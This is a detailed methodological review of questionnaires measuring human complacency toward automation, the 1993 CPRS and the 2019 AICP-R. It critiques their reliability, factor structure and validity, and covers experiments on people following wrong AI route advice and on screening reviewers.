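When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is zero. When people who score high on one item score high on all of them, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. Singh and colleagues cite 0.7 as adequate for a new measure and 0.8 as the minimum for a widely used one. A high alpha is evidence that the items measure something in common, but not that they measure complacency.

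The published alphas are very high, at 0.90 for the whole scale and between 0.82 and 0.97 for the five factors, but they conflict with the eigenvalues in the same paper. For a scale of *k* items, alpha cannot exceed *k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/largest eigenvalue)*. With 16 items and a largest eigenvalue of 3.05, the limit is about 0.72. The alpha of 0.97 for the four general items has the same problem, because four items that consistent would by themselves produce an eigenvalue of about 3.7. There may be a misprint, or the researchers may have calculated alpha in an unusual way.

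The scores seemed stable over time. Three months later, 44 of the students returned a second copy by post, and their two scores correlated at 0.87. The students who replied may also have filled in the form more carefully than the rest. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested students but no pilots, and had no evidence yet that the scores predicted anyone's behaviour.

### Do high scorers miss more failures?

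In a small first test of that, Singh et al. (1993), *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, had 24 non-pilots do the same three tasks as in the main 1993 experiment. The participants also took the CPRS, along with a personality test of extraversion and a checklist on how energetic they felt. Among people above the median CPRS score, the correlation between score and detection rate was −0.42, meaning that those with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures. This relationship was not found among the low scorers.

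A median split of 24 people leaves about 12 in each half. With 12 people, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a result of −0.42 is compatible with a true value between about −0.8 and +0.2. Splitting the group also gave the researchers two more chances to find a correlation. Attitudes may matter only above a certain level, but to support that, the researchers would have needed to show that the correlation differed between the two halves, which takes far more than 24 people.

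Detection was much better when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant, so with a dozen high scorers the correlation could also depend partly on which of them happened to get which type. The researchers described the relationship as modest. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. When reliability was constant, people who felt energetic caught more failures at first.

### Boredom and absentmindedness

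Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues ran a larger test for NASA in 2001, with 40 undergraduates and the same three tasks. According to MITRE's review, each student completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart. The researchers again split the group at the median CPRS score. They also measured how easily the students got bored and how absentminded they were, using a questionnaire with items such as how often a person fails to notice signposts.

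Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reports that high scorers whose automation had constant reliability were worse at monitoring than the other three groups, which did about equally well. The distinction between potential and behaviour predicts this result, since the attitude impaired monitoring only in the conditions already known to produce complacency. The result is better evidence than the correlation from 24 people, though each of the four groups had only about ten members if they were equal in size.

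High scorers also did much worse at tracking, with an average error of 30 compared with 16 for low scorers, and they rated the work as more demanding. Doing worse at both tasks suggests that they had a more general difficulty with the simulation, because neglecting the gauges to concentrate on the joystick should have improved their tracking. The attention account fits better with another result from the same study, in which students whose automation had constant reliability tracked more accurately than those whose automation had variable reliability. Singh and colleagues had looked for this trade-off in 1997 and not found it.

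CPRS scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with absentmindedness. People with high CPRS scores averaged 26 on the boredom scale, which has 28 yes-or-no questions, and people with low scores averaged 15. Prinzel's explanation is that absentminded people divide their attention poorly and cope by leaving more to the machine, while boredom makes people less vigilant. Parasuraman and colleagues had discounted boredom in 1993 because people who had the dullest job, only watching the gauges, missed almost nothing.

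With correlations this high, the CPRS may predict missed failures only because it partly measures absentmindedness, if absentminded people also miss more failures. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the CPRS still predicts misses among people who are equally absentminded, and 40 students are too few for that. It is also odd that opinions about cash machines and card catalogues correlate so strongly with overlooking signposts, and the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. DeVries's master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001), reaches the same conclusion with the same three measures, but it appears to describe the same experiment and should not count as a second one.

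Other traits may also matter. Prinzel found in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) that people who were confident in their ability to monitor were less likely to become complacent, but also used automation less to manage their workload.

### The scale falls apart in 2019

Over the next 25 years, researchers often added all the CPRS items into one score, as if the scale measured a single attitude. Others scored the four factors separately but found few clear differences in their effects. In 2019, researchers developing a replacement tested it and the CPRS on 475 people recruited online, but they could obtain only the 12 published CPRS items.

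The researchers tested the four-factor model with confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, then tests how well that model reproduces the correlations in new data. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming that the items are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. The four-factor model scored 0.71 and a single-factor model scored 0.76. The four-factor model also gave impossible negative values for the unexplained variance of two items, which the researchers had to set to zero before they could continue.

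The alphas of the four factors had fallen too, most of them drastically.

| Factor | Number of items | Alpha in 1993 | Alpha in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 4 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | 3 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Trust | 3 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 2 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The 2019 researchers suggest that the original sample may have been too small to give a stable result. The 1993 analysis had fewer than ten people per item, and Costello and Osborne (2005) found that factor analyses with ten people per item recovered the correct structure only 60% of the time. Another possible explanation is that some of the technologies had gone out of use. Someone who has never programmed a video recorder or searched a card catalogue has to guess, which adds noise.

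Their third suggestion, that four items were missing, is less convincing. The missing items were the general ones, and the remaining 12 include every item from the four factors that failed to fit. The omission could have affected the single-factor model, but it can't explain why the two safety items no longer went together.

The alpha for all 12 items was 0.74, close to the upper limit of 0.72 that the 1993 eigenvalue implies for the original 16. The scale may therefore never have been as consistent as its published figures indicated, and it may have lost less consistency with age than the table suggests.

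In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley replaced the old devices in the questionnaire with current technology and gave the new version to 99 psychology students at the University of Utah, expecting frequent users of each technology to score higher. Two of the 24 comparisons between heavy and light users were statistically significant, both for the same technology, and chance alone would produce about one. Radley sorted the new items into the original four subscales without testing whether they belonged there.

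## The revised scale of 2019: items, structure and validity

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) retested the CPRS and developed a scale to replace it. The CPRS items ask about attitudes to particular devices, but by 2019 most researchers thought of complacency as a matter of attention, so the new scale's statements are about workload and monitoring. It is called the revised Automation-Induced Complacency Potential scale (AICP-R), although it contains no item from the CPRS.

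The 2019 paper describes complacency potential as a person's "propensity to engage in suboptimal monitoring of automation". This is closer to behaviour than the 1993 idea of overconfidence, but it is hard to ask about. People can report in a questionnaire how inclined they are to watch a machine, but whether their monitoring would be suboptimal depends on the machine.

### Ten statements about work and watching

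Stephanie Merritt, a psychologist who studies trust in automation, wrote most of the items. She and her colleagues worked from the published research and stopped after ten statements, when new ones began to repeat the old ones. They kept all ten, whereas Singh and colleagues had narrowed 100 statements to 16 scored items. Keeping all ten avoided selecting items that happened to work best in one sample, but it left no spare items to replace weak ones. The content also depends heavily on one expert's reading of the literature.

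The items mention workload because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Mentioning other work also gives respondents a reason to admit that they might look away from a machine. Without that reason, nearly everyone would probably say they would monitor it, and an item that everyone answers alike cannot distinguish one person from another.

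Merritt and colleagues named no technologies in the revised scale, for three reasons. Devices go out of date, and people have to guess about those they have never used, both of which were problems with the CPRS. Automation is also now so common that a scale built on particular devices would need a great many items to cover it. General wording lets respondents think of whatever machines they know, but one person may have a spell checker in mind and another a car that steers itself, so the same answer can describe very different habits.

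The table paraphrases the ten items. The last two columns give each item's average answer on a five-point scale and its loading on its factor. Items 5 and 8 are worded in favour of watching the machine, so the table gives their averages after reversing the scores.

| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Scale | Average | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With a lot to do, it makes sense to hand a task to automation | Alleviating Workload | 4.02 | 0.77 |
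| 2 | If life were busy, I would leave some tasks to an automated system | Alleviating Workload | 4.09 | 0.78 |
| 3 | People should use automation to lighten their workload | Alleviating Workload | 4.22 | 0.68 |
| 4 | If automation can help with one thing, I should attend more to my other tasks | Alleviating Workload | 4.02 | 0.72 |
| 5 (reversed) | I should pay attention to how an aid performs, even if it can help me | Monitoring | 1.99 | 0.49 |
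| 6 | Interruptions bother me less when automation covers part of the work | Alleviating Workload | 3.82 | 0.63 |
| 7 | Monitoring an automated system constantly wastes time | Monitoring | 2.82 | 0.54 |
| 8 (reversed) | I am likely to watch automation carefully for errors, even with a lot to do | Monitoring | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| 9 | Running automation doesn't usually need much attention | Monitoring | 3.05 | 0.67 |
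| 10 | Watching automation carefully takes time from more important or interesting things | Monitoring | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Every item in the Alleviating Workload scale refers to workload, other tasks or interruptions, and items 1 and 2 explicitly put the respondent in a busy situation. In the Monitoring scale, only item 8 does so. Item 10 hints at competing demands, and items 5, 7 and 9 do not mention any. The items therefore only weakly support Merritt and colleagues' description of the Monitoring scale as a measure of monitoring under high workload. Respondents may still have been thinking about being busy when they answered the Monitoring items, but only if they had read the workload items first.

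Mentioning workload made little difference to how much answers to the Monitoring items varied. Answers to items 7, 9 and 10 had standard deviations of around 1, about the same as item 8. Answers varied least on the Alleviating Workload scale, where the averages were close to 4 and nobody strongly disagreed that automation should ease people's work. Most people seem to find these statements obvious. Because the Monitoring items are worded generally, they also make sense for someone with a single task, such as a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis.

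Of the five Monitoring items, item 5 is about what a person should do, item 8 is about what the person is likely to do, and the other three are about whether watching is worth the trouble. Before scores were reversed, average agreement was 4.0 with item 5, which says that people should pay attention to an aid, and 3.3 with item 8, which says that they are likely to watch carefully when busy. The wording of the two items differs in other ways too, so the difference in agreement is only a hint that people expect to watch less than they think they should.

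Moray and Inagaki's objection to the monitoring experiments also applies to the questionnaire. Their ideal supervisor would agree that constantly monitoring a very reliable machine is a waste of time and that such a machine usually needs little attention. Item 10 is true of almost any machine, since time spent watching it can't be spent on anything else. A high score may therefore reflect either neglect or a correct judgment of how much monitoring machines need.

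### Why there are two scores

Merritt and colleagues recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and paid each of them $0.50 to answer 60 questions. They removed 16 people whose answers looked careless on at least two of three statistical checks, for example because of long runs of identical answers. They removed another nine whose combinations of answers were extremely unusual. The remaining 475 were aged 19 to 75, with an average age of 35.

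The researchers then split these people at random into two groups. They looked for factors in the first group's answers and tested the result on the 236 people in the second. This is good practice because any pattern found by searching is partly due to chance, and testing it on the same answers would make it look stronger than it is. Both groups came from the same website, however, so the split does not protect against peculiarities of the whole sample.

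In the first group, the researchers kept only the factors that were clearly larger than those random numbers would produce, a stricter rule than the one Singh and colleagues had used in 1993. Two factors remained, and the analysis allowed them to correlate. The five items on handing over work loaded on one factor at 0.63 to 0.78, and the five on watching loaded on the other at 0.49 to 0.67.

The first group had about 24 people per item, compared with fewer than ten in the CPRS analysis. But Costello and Osborne found that even with 20 people per item, factor analyses recovered the correct structure only 70% of the time, so the test on the second group was useful.

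In that test the two-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.92, just above the usual minimum of 0.90. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), a similar measure that penalises complicated models more heavily, was 0.89, just below it. A third measure, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), starts from the total mismatch between the model and the data, χ², and relates it to the model's degrees of freedom, *df*, which are the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. For *N* people,

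*RMSEA = √((χ² − df) ÷ (df × (N − 1)))*

With χ² = 84.33, 34 degrees of freedom and 236 people, the RMSEA is 0.08, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.10. Smaller values are better, and researchers often treat 0.08 as the upper limit of an acceptable fit. Merritt and colleagues call the fit "good" in one sentence and adequate in another, and adequate seems right. A one-factor model fit much worse, with a χ² of 317.97, which gives an RMSEA of about 0.19 by the same formula.

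Across all 475 people, Cronbach's alpha was 0.84 for the Alleviating Workload scale and 0.77 for the Monitoring scale. Both figures agree with the published correlations between the items, unlike the alphas of 1993. Item 5 is the weakest, and a calculation from the same correlations shows that the Monitoring scale would be just as consistent without it. It correlates more strongly with item 8 (0.41) than with the other three items (0.22 to 0.28), perhaps partly because items 5 and 8 are both reversed and both begin with "Even". Reversed items in another questionnaire in the same study did so badly that the researchers left them out of its scores.

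The two scales correlated at only 0.14, sharing about 2% of their variation. This may be partly due to the bunched answers on the workload items, since correlations are weaker when people hardly differ on a scale. But the correlation between the underlying factors, which corrects for unreliable measurement, was still only 0.21. Merritt and colleagues conclude that the scales are separate measures and should not be treated as two parts of one.

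The ten answers should therefore not be added together. A person who averages 4.6 on Alleviating Workload and 2.0 on Monitoring has the same ten-item average, 3.3, as a person who averages 2.8 and 3.8. The first gladly hands work to machines and then watches them, while the second is reluctant to hand over work but sees little point in watching a machine once it is running. If either is at risk of missing a failure, it is the second, but the total does not show this.

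A researcher who adds up all ten items may not notice the problem, because the published correlations imply a respectable alpha of about 0.76. A scale can reach that figure simply by containing two groups of items that are each internally consistent. Experiments can also affect the two scores differently. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), explanations of an AI system's advice lowered scores on alleviating workload but not on neglecting to monitor. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for modelling and measuring human factors in cybersecurity, lists the AICP-R as a 10-item questionnaire on attitudes to using and monitoring automation. A reader of that description could easily assume the questionnaire gives a single score.

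### Scoring one respondent

Suppose a respondent gives these answers to the five Monitoring items, where 1 means strongly disagree and 5 means strongly agree.

| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

The scorer reverses an item by subtracting the answer from 6. The five scores add up to 17, so the mean is 3.4. Despite the scale's name, a higher value means less inclination to monitor.

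The raw answers also average 3.4, but only because the two reversals happen to cancel out. If the respondent had answered 4 to item 8, the correct score would be 3.0, and a scorer who forgot to reverse the items would get 3.8. Someone who strongly agreed with all five statements, including those that contradict each other, would also score 3.4, so it helps to check the individual answers before reading much into a mean.

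The scale has no norms (published scores from a large, representative group with which to compare a person) and no cut-off above which someone counts as prone to complacency. The 2019 sample is the obvious comparison, but the paper gives two different averages for it. The five item averages in the table above have a mean of 2.81, while a later table of correlations gives a mean of 3.00 for the whole Monitoring scale. The two figures should match. Forgetting to reverse item 5, item 8 or both would give 3.21, 2.91 or 3.31, so that mistake doesn't explain the difference.

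The standard deviation also differs between the later table, which gives 0.60, and the figures for the individual items, which imply about 0.69. The respondent is somewhat above average on either set of numbers, by 0.9 standard deviations on one and 0.7 on the other.

A single score is imprecise in any case. With an alpha of 0.77, the usual formula for measurement error gives a margin of about 0.6 points either way, so the respondent's true level could plausibly be between 2.8 and 4.0. That range includes people with an average inclination to watch machines and people with very little. The scale may be good enough for comparing groups, but it would give an airline only weak grounds for rejecting an individual pilot.

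### Trust, the CPRS and multitasking

A new questionnaire should correlate with measures of related attitudes, but not so strongly that it merely repeats them. Merritt and colleagues compared the two scales with the 12 available CPRS items and with four other measures. These were general propensity to trust machines, high expectations (the belief that automation performs more or less flawlessly), all-or-none thinking (the belief that a machine that makes an error must be broken), and how much people like doing several tasks at once.

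| Measure | Correlation with Alleviating Workload | Correlation with Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| CPRS, 12 items | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| High expectations | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| All-or-none thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Preference for multitasking | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The Alleviating Workload scale correlates with the CPRS at 0.54, and the two correlate about equally with propensity to trust machines. Both seem to measure, at least in part, whether people like having machines do things for them. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the Alleviating Workload scale may predict whether people switch automation on when they have the choice. The scale has little to do with whether they check the automation afterwards.

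The Monitoring scale has almost nothing in common with the CPRS. If complacency means inadequate checking, studies using the two scales measured different things under the same name, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

The weak link between the Monitoring scale and trust is more surprising, because Bailey and Scerbo had found that people who trusted a system more monitored it worse. But they asked about trust in the system that people were supervising, and a person can be wary of machines in general and still come to rely on a particular one. Workload can also draw attention away from a machine that nobody especially trusts. The correlation of 0.26 with high expectations makes sense, since people who think automation is nearly flawless have less reason to watch it. It is probably an underestimate, because the measure of high expectations was not very consistent (alpha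 = 0.69).

A preference for multitasking was nearly unrelated to either scale, so the Monitoring scale does not simply measure that preference. Merritt and colleagues did not report on boredom or absentmindedness, which had correlated strongly with the CPRS in Prinzel's study for NASA. The 2019 results therefore can't rule out that high Monitoring scores partly reflect inattentiveness.

### Predicting what people say they would do

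To be a valid measure of complacency potential, the Monitoring scale has to predict complacent behaviour. Merritt and colleagues used hypothetical questions instead of observing behaviour. They asked people to imagine being very busy and to rate, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly), how often they would monitor the automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot in a full passenger jet.

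Scores on the Monitoring scale correlated at −0.38 with these answers and so accounted for about 14% of the variation in them. The correlation was −0.07 for the Alleviating Workload scale and −0.08 for the CPRS. The researchers also put the measures into a regression, which estimates what each one contributes while holding the others constant. The Monitoring scale still made a clear contribution in this analysis, but the Alleviating Workload scale added nothing detectable. The five older measures explained 6% of the variation on their own, and adding the two new scales raised this to 16%.

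The paper's abstract wrongly gives the correlation as "*r* = -0.42", a larger figure that matches an unstandardized coefficient from the first regression. That coefficient means that people who scored one point higher on the Monitoring scale placed themselves 0.42 points lower on the scale from never to constantly. The mistake is small, but a reviewer who collects correlations from abstracts would copy it.

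The coefficient also suggests which of the conflicting averages is right, because an unstandardized coefficient depends on the spread of both variables. With a correlation of −0.38, a standard deviation of 0.69 on the Monitoring scale would give a coefficient of about −0.43, while one of 0.60 would give about −0.49. The reported −0.42 fits the item figures much better, so the average of 2.81 is probably more reliable too.

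More seriously, Merritt and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the result. In the results section, they write that people with higher Monitoring scores "were less complacent". In the discussion, they write that higher scores went with "lower preferences to monitor", which would make those people more complacent.

The scoring shows that the interpretation of the negative correlation in the discussion is correct and the one in the results section is not. People score high on the Monitoring scale by agreeing that watching is unnecessary and a waste of time, and by denying that they are likely to watch for errors. The researchers call the outcome "hypothetical complacency" but do not mention reversing its answers, which run from never monitoring to constantly monitoring. A high value therefore means frequent monitoring, the opposite of complacency. The negative correlation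 means that people who see little point in watching automation say they would watch it less. The error in the results section probably comes from taking the outcome's name at face value.

If the researchers had in fact reversed the outcome, the results would be strange, because the people who consider monitoring a waste of time would be the ones who said they would do the most of it. The average outcome of 3.75 would also mean that the typical respondent expected to monitor a self-driving car or a jet's autopilot closer to never than to constantly. An employer who relied on the wrong sentence would pick the people least inclined to monitor.

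### How much the correlation proves

The scale and the outcome are both self-reports collected in the same sitting, so they can correlate for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Some people agree with most statements, some want to appear careful, and someone who has just called monitoring a waste of time may not want to contradict themselves a few questions later.

Still, a general habit of answering in a certain way would also have affected the other questionnaires, which used the same method, and most of them barely correlated with the outcome. The overlap in content is harder to dismiss. Item 8 is about whether people are likely to watch automation carefully when they have a lot to do, and the outcome is about how often they would monitor it under that condition in five specific cases. The two therefore correlate partly because they measure the same thing.

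A correlation of −0.38 is not very high for a scale meant to capture one tendency across all machines. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures would strengthen it only to about −0.48. People's general view of watching machines evidently leaves much of what they say about a self-driving car or an autopilot unexplained.

The researchers had included five less dangerous devices in the outcome measure, such as an automated vacuum cleaner and a spell checker. They dropped these devices because the answers formed a separate factor and seemed to be mostly error. The questions may simply have been poor, or people who would neglect a vacuum cleaner may not be especially likely to neglect an autopilot. Either way, the published correlation applies only to dangerous situations, including being in charge of a passenger jet, which few respondents can ever have experienced.

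The outcome also has no standard for how much monitoring would be enough. A person who would check an autopilot "constantly" gets a better score than one who would check it often, but a pilot who only watched the autopilot would be neglecting the rest of the flight. No question of this kind could identify the students in the life-support simulator who opened every reading but failed to take in what it showed, because they could have said truthfully that they checked all the time.

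The CPRS result is another reason for caution about imagined behaviour. In Prinzel's study, high scorers on the CPRS whose automation had constant reliability missed more failures in a simulator, yet in 2019 the CPRS was nearly unrelated to how often people said they would monitor. Perhaps the simulator result, with about ten people per group, was a fluke. The shortened CPRS of 2019 may also have been too poor a measure to predict anything. But people may miss failures for reasons they cannot report in advance, and a scale that predicts their intentions could then still fail to predict their mistakes.

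Merritt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that their respondents mainly knew everyday, low-stakes automation such as in-car navigation, and that commercial pilots might answer differently. People also tend to take fewer risks when the stakes are real than when they are imaginary. If nearly everyone watches a dangerous machine closely in real life, people will differ too little for a questionnaire to predict much. Clear rules could have a similar effect. An officer who has to plot the ship's position every hour will do so whatever he thinks of monitoring, although hourly plotting did not prevent the Royal Majesty from running aground.

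The researchers also acknowledge that nobody had tested whether complacency potential carries over from one machine to another. They suggest asking the same people about several specific technologies, to see whether people differ from each other more than each person varies from one machine to the next. To test the link to behaviour, they recommend tracking people's eyes or timing how long they take to notice that an aid has failed. They also recommend giving the same people the older CPRS, to find out whether the Monitoring scale predicts anything that the CPRS does not.

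## Does the scale predict what people do?

In 2019 the developers of the AICP-R asked people only how often they would monitor a machine in imagined situations. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, Lydia Harbarth and three colleagues gave people advice that was sometimes wrong, recorded who followed it, and then had everyone fill in the AICP-R. Neither the Alleviating Workload scale nor the Monitoring scale correlated significantly with what people had done.

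### Nineteen routes and four wrong recommendations

The experiment ran online and took about 14 minutes. Of the 146 people who signed up, 104 finished, and the researchers excluded 14 of those, mostly for taking too little or too much time. The remaining 90 were aged 18 to 65, and nearly all had a driving licence.

Each participant solved 19 routing problems, with no second task. A map showed an initial route, an alternative recommended by an AI system, and a warning label at the site of a traffic disruption. In 15 problems the disruption was on the initial route, so the advice to switch was right. In the other four it was not, so the initial route was still faster and the advice was wrong. Participants could check the advice by comparing the label's position with the two routes. The AI was fake, and its recommendations were all prepared in advance. The researchers told participants that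 the system was not perfect and asked them to decide as quickly as possible, but never told them whether they had chosen correctly.

For some participants, chosen at random, the system also displayed the cause of the disruption, such as an accident or snowfall, and the purpose of switching, such as avoiding a traffic jam. Harbarth and colleagues expected these reasons to make errors easier to spot. They measured complacent behaviour as the share of the four wrong recommendations that a person followed.

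The reasons had the opposite effect. The median participant followed two of the four wrong recommendations when the system gave reasons and one when it did not. If the groups were equal in size, the published test statistic implies about a 76% chance that a random person who got reasons followed more wrong advice than a random person who got none, counting ties as half. Those who got reasons were also slightly less likely to follow correct advice, so the reasons left people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more compliant.

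The researchers suggest that details about an accident may have distracted people from where it was, that a vivid cause may have made the advice seem more plausible, or that people accept almost any justification, but they did not measure any of these. The experiment's design may be a simpler explanation. In the four cases where the recommendation was wrong, a reason such as avoiding a traffic jam implied that the disruption was in the way, so these participants had to see through a misleading statement as well as a misleading recommendation. Wright and colleagues, whose 2020 experiment was the model for the task, had found the least complacency when the system gave reasons of this kind, though their participants were also doing other work.

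Following wrong advice, known as a commission error, does not show whether a person failed to check or checked badly, and it may not even show much reliance. Participants rejected about one in five of the correct recommendations and followed 46% of the wrong ones, close to the rate expected from guessing. On average they chose the right route about 14.2 times out of 19, slightly less often than the 15 times they would have been right by following every recommendation without looking at the map.

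### How much the null result rules out

With 90 people, any correlation stronger than about 0.21 in either direction would have been statistically significant, so both scales must have correlated with behaviour more weakly than that. The study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link, though a weak one is still possible.

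The measure of behaviour also made a link hard to find, because each person's score came from only four recommendations and so depended heavily on luck, which no questionnaire can predict. In both groups the middle half of the scores spanned just one recommendation, which is what chance alone would produce if everyone in a group were equally likely to accept wrong advice. This does not prove that people did not differ, because medians and quartiles are too coarse to show that.

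Pooling the two groups may also have hidden a link between Alleviating Workload scores and following wrong advice. People who got reasons scored lower on Alleviating Workload but followed more wrong advice, which lowers the overall correlation by about 0.1 on a rough calculation. Correlations within each group would avoid this problem.

As in 2019, Monitoring scores did agree with what people said about themselves. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the AI blindly, 88% said no. Those who said yes tended to have higher Monitoring scores, which indicate less inclination to watch.

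Performance expectancy, meaning how useful participants considered the AI for the task, was a somewhat better predictor. It strongly predicted Alleviating Workload scores (standardised coefficient 0.50), but not Monitoring scores (0.20) or behaviour across the whole sample (0.12). Among people who got reasons, however, those who considered the AI more useful followed more of its wrong advice. The behavioural scores were therefore probably not all due to chance, although participants rated the AI's usefulness after the task and may have been describing how they had just used it.

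### Scores that change after using a system

Everyone filled in the AICP-R after the routing problems, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the scale predicts what people do. It is a better test of whether a system can change people's scores. Scores on Alleviating Workload averaged 3.74 among people who got reasons and 4.09 among those who did not, a significant difference (p = 0.028). Monitoring scores did not differ significantly.

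Harbarth and colleagues conclude that the first scale is more sensitive to the system than the second, Monitoring, but their evidence is weak. The published averages imply Monitoring scores of about 2.60 with reasons and 2.83 without, a gap in the same direction as the first scale's and not much smaller. A joint test of both scales was not significant either (p = 0.089).

Giving people the questionnaire after the task creates another problem, because their performance may affect their answers. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. The miss was caught by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. If complacency scores respond in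 the same way, a person who misses a failure may score higher because nothing seemed to go wrong. A correlation between scores and performance would then look like evidence that the scale predicts performance, when performance had in fact affected the scores.

The routing experiment also tested a German version of the AICP-R, in which the researchers replaced "automation" with "AI". The two-factor structure fitted acceptably and a single factor did not. Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 for Alleviating Workload and 0.83 for Monitoring. The two underlying factors correlated more strongly than in 2019 (0.36 compared with 0.21) but were still distinct. These results are encouraging for the translation, but 90 people is a small sample for a factor analysis of ten items, about as small relative to the number of items as the sample used to develop the CPRS.

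### A trait, an attitude or a response to one system

The AICP-R treats complacency potential as a trait that stays with people from one machine to the next, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model it develops through a person's interaction with a particular system. The routing experiment seems to favour the model, since a quarter of an hour with one version of a system or another was apparently enough to shift one of the scores.

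Part of that shift may come from the wording. One item in the adapted scale concerns delegating a task to "the AI", and people who had just used an AI may have answered about that one. A shift in averages is also compatible with a stable trait. If everybody's score drops by a third of a point after using a system that gives reasons, their ranking stays the same. Researchers would have to test the same people more than once to see whether the ranking holds, and neither the 2019 study nor the routing experiment did.

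Research on trust offers some indirect evidence. McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), first asked 270 people how much they tended to trust machines in general. Each person then read about a self-driving car, a virtual shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. Once the researchers accounted for trust in that particular system, the general tendency no longer predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations. People with a stronger general tendency did place more trust in systems that had performed well, so the tendency may still have influenced their intentions indirectly. The study again measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

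People's trust in a particular automated system only partly predicts how they behave with it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people's trust in an automated adviser correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed it, which leaves nearly 80% of the variation unexplained. A questionnaire about automation in general is unlikely to predict behaviour better.

Personality changes slowly, so a link between personality and complacency would be better evidence for a stable tendency. In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) had 48 people do several tasks on an open-source simulator, and collected complacency scale scores, performance measures and recordings of brain activity. People low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness or high in openness were more likely to show complacency, while extraversion and neuroticism made no significant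 difference. Low conscientiousness could plausibly cause poor checking. But the study tested five traits against several outcomes in a sample of 48, so some of these links could easily be due to chance, and the result needs repeating with a new group.

Researchers could settle the matter by having the same people supervise several systems and dividing the differences in their checking into parts:

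*checking = overall average + person + system + person × system + chance*

If complacency potential is a stable trait, much of the variation in checking should be between people, because the same people will check too little whatever machine they use. If the 2010 model is right, much of the variation should come from the interaction between person and system, with one person neglecting the autopilot and another the spell checker. Each person would have to use each system on several occasions, because otherwise chance variation could be mistaken for that interaction.

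On present evidence, the Alleviating Workload scale looks most like a measure of people's general attitude to using machines, which recent experience can influence. The Monitoring scale may measure something more stable, but a non-significant change in 90 people is weak evidence for that.

### Choosing reviewers by questionnaire

Employers want to identify people who will keep checking automated systems. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) examined the broader question of which abilities people need to work with automation, in a study for the US Air Force titled *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*. An organisation that finds the CPRS and the AICP-R listed in *MORPHEUS* might be tempted to screen its staff with them.

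Using the AICP-R to screen job applicants isn't justified at present. Suppose that Monitoring scores correlate at 0.2 with accepting wrong advice, which is a generous assumption, and that an employer rejects the fifth of applicants who score highest. The remaining applicants' average acceptance of wrong advice would be only about 0.07 standard deviations lower. In the routing experiment, they would accept about 44% of the wrong recommendations instead of 46%, whereas leaving out the system's reasons made a difference of about 25 percentage points. About two in five of the rejected applicants would have been better than average at resisting wrong advice.

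The correlation would probably be even weaker among real applicants, because anyone applying for a job as a reviewer can guess how an employer wants them to respond to a statement that constant monitoring is a waste of time. Selecting for suspicion also has a drawback. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that rejecting correct AI output can be as harmful as accepting errors.

A study that could support using the questionnaire for selection would give it to working reviewers weeks before the test, so that their performance could not affect their answers. It would then plant errors in the AI output they review. A quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024), offers a partial model. Of the 196 students, some answered 30 difficult questions on their own as a control group, and the others had a simulated chatbot that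 gave false information on 9 of the questions. On those 9, one of the four possible answers matched the false information, so the researchers could see who had believed it. The analysis also measured people's ability to distinguish true output from false separately from their general readiness to accept it, whereas a simple count of accepted errors combines the two.

Pak and colleagues collected trust ratings but did not use the AICP-R. They also told students after every question whether their answer was right, feedback that few real reviewers can expect. A selection study would have to omit this feedback and record checking separately from errors. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes eye tracking as suitable where the automation has its own area of the screen. For written AI output, a log of the sources a reviewer opens would be more informative.

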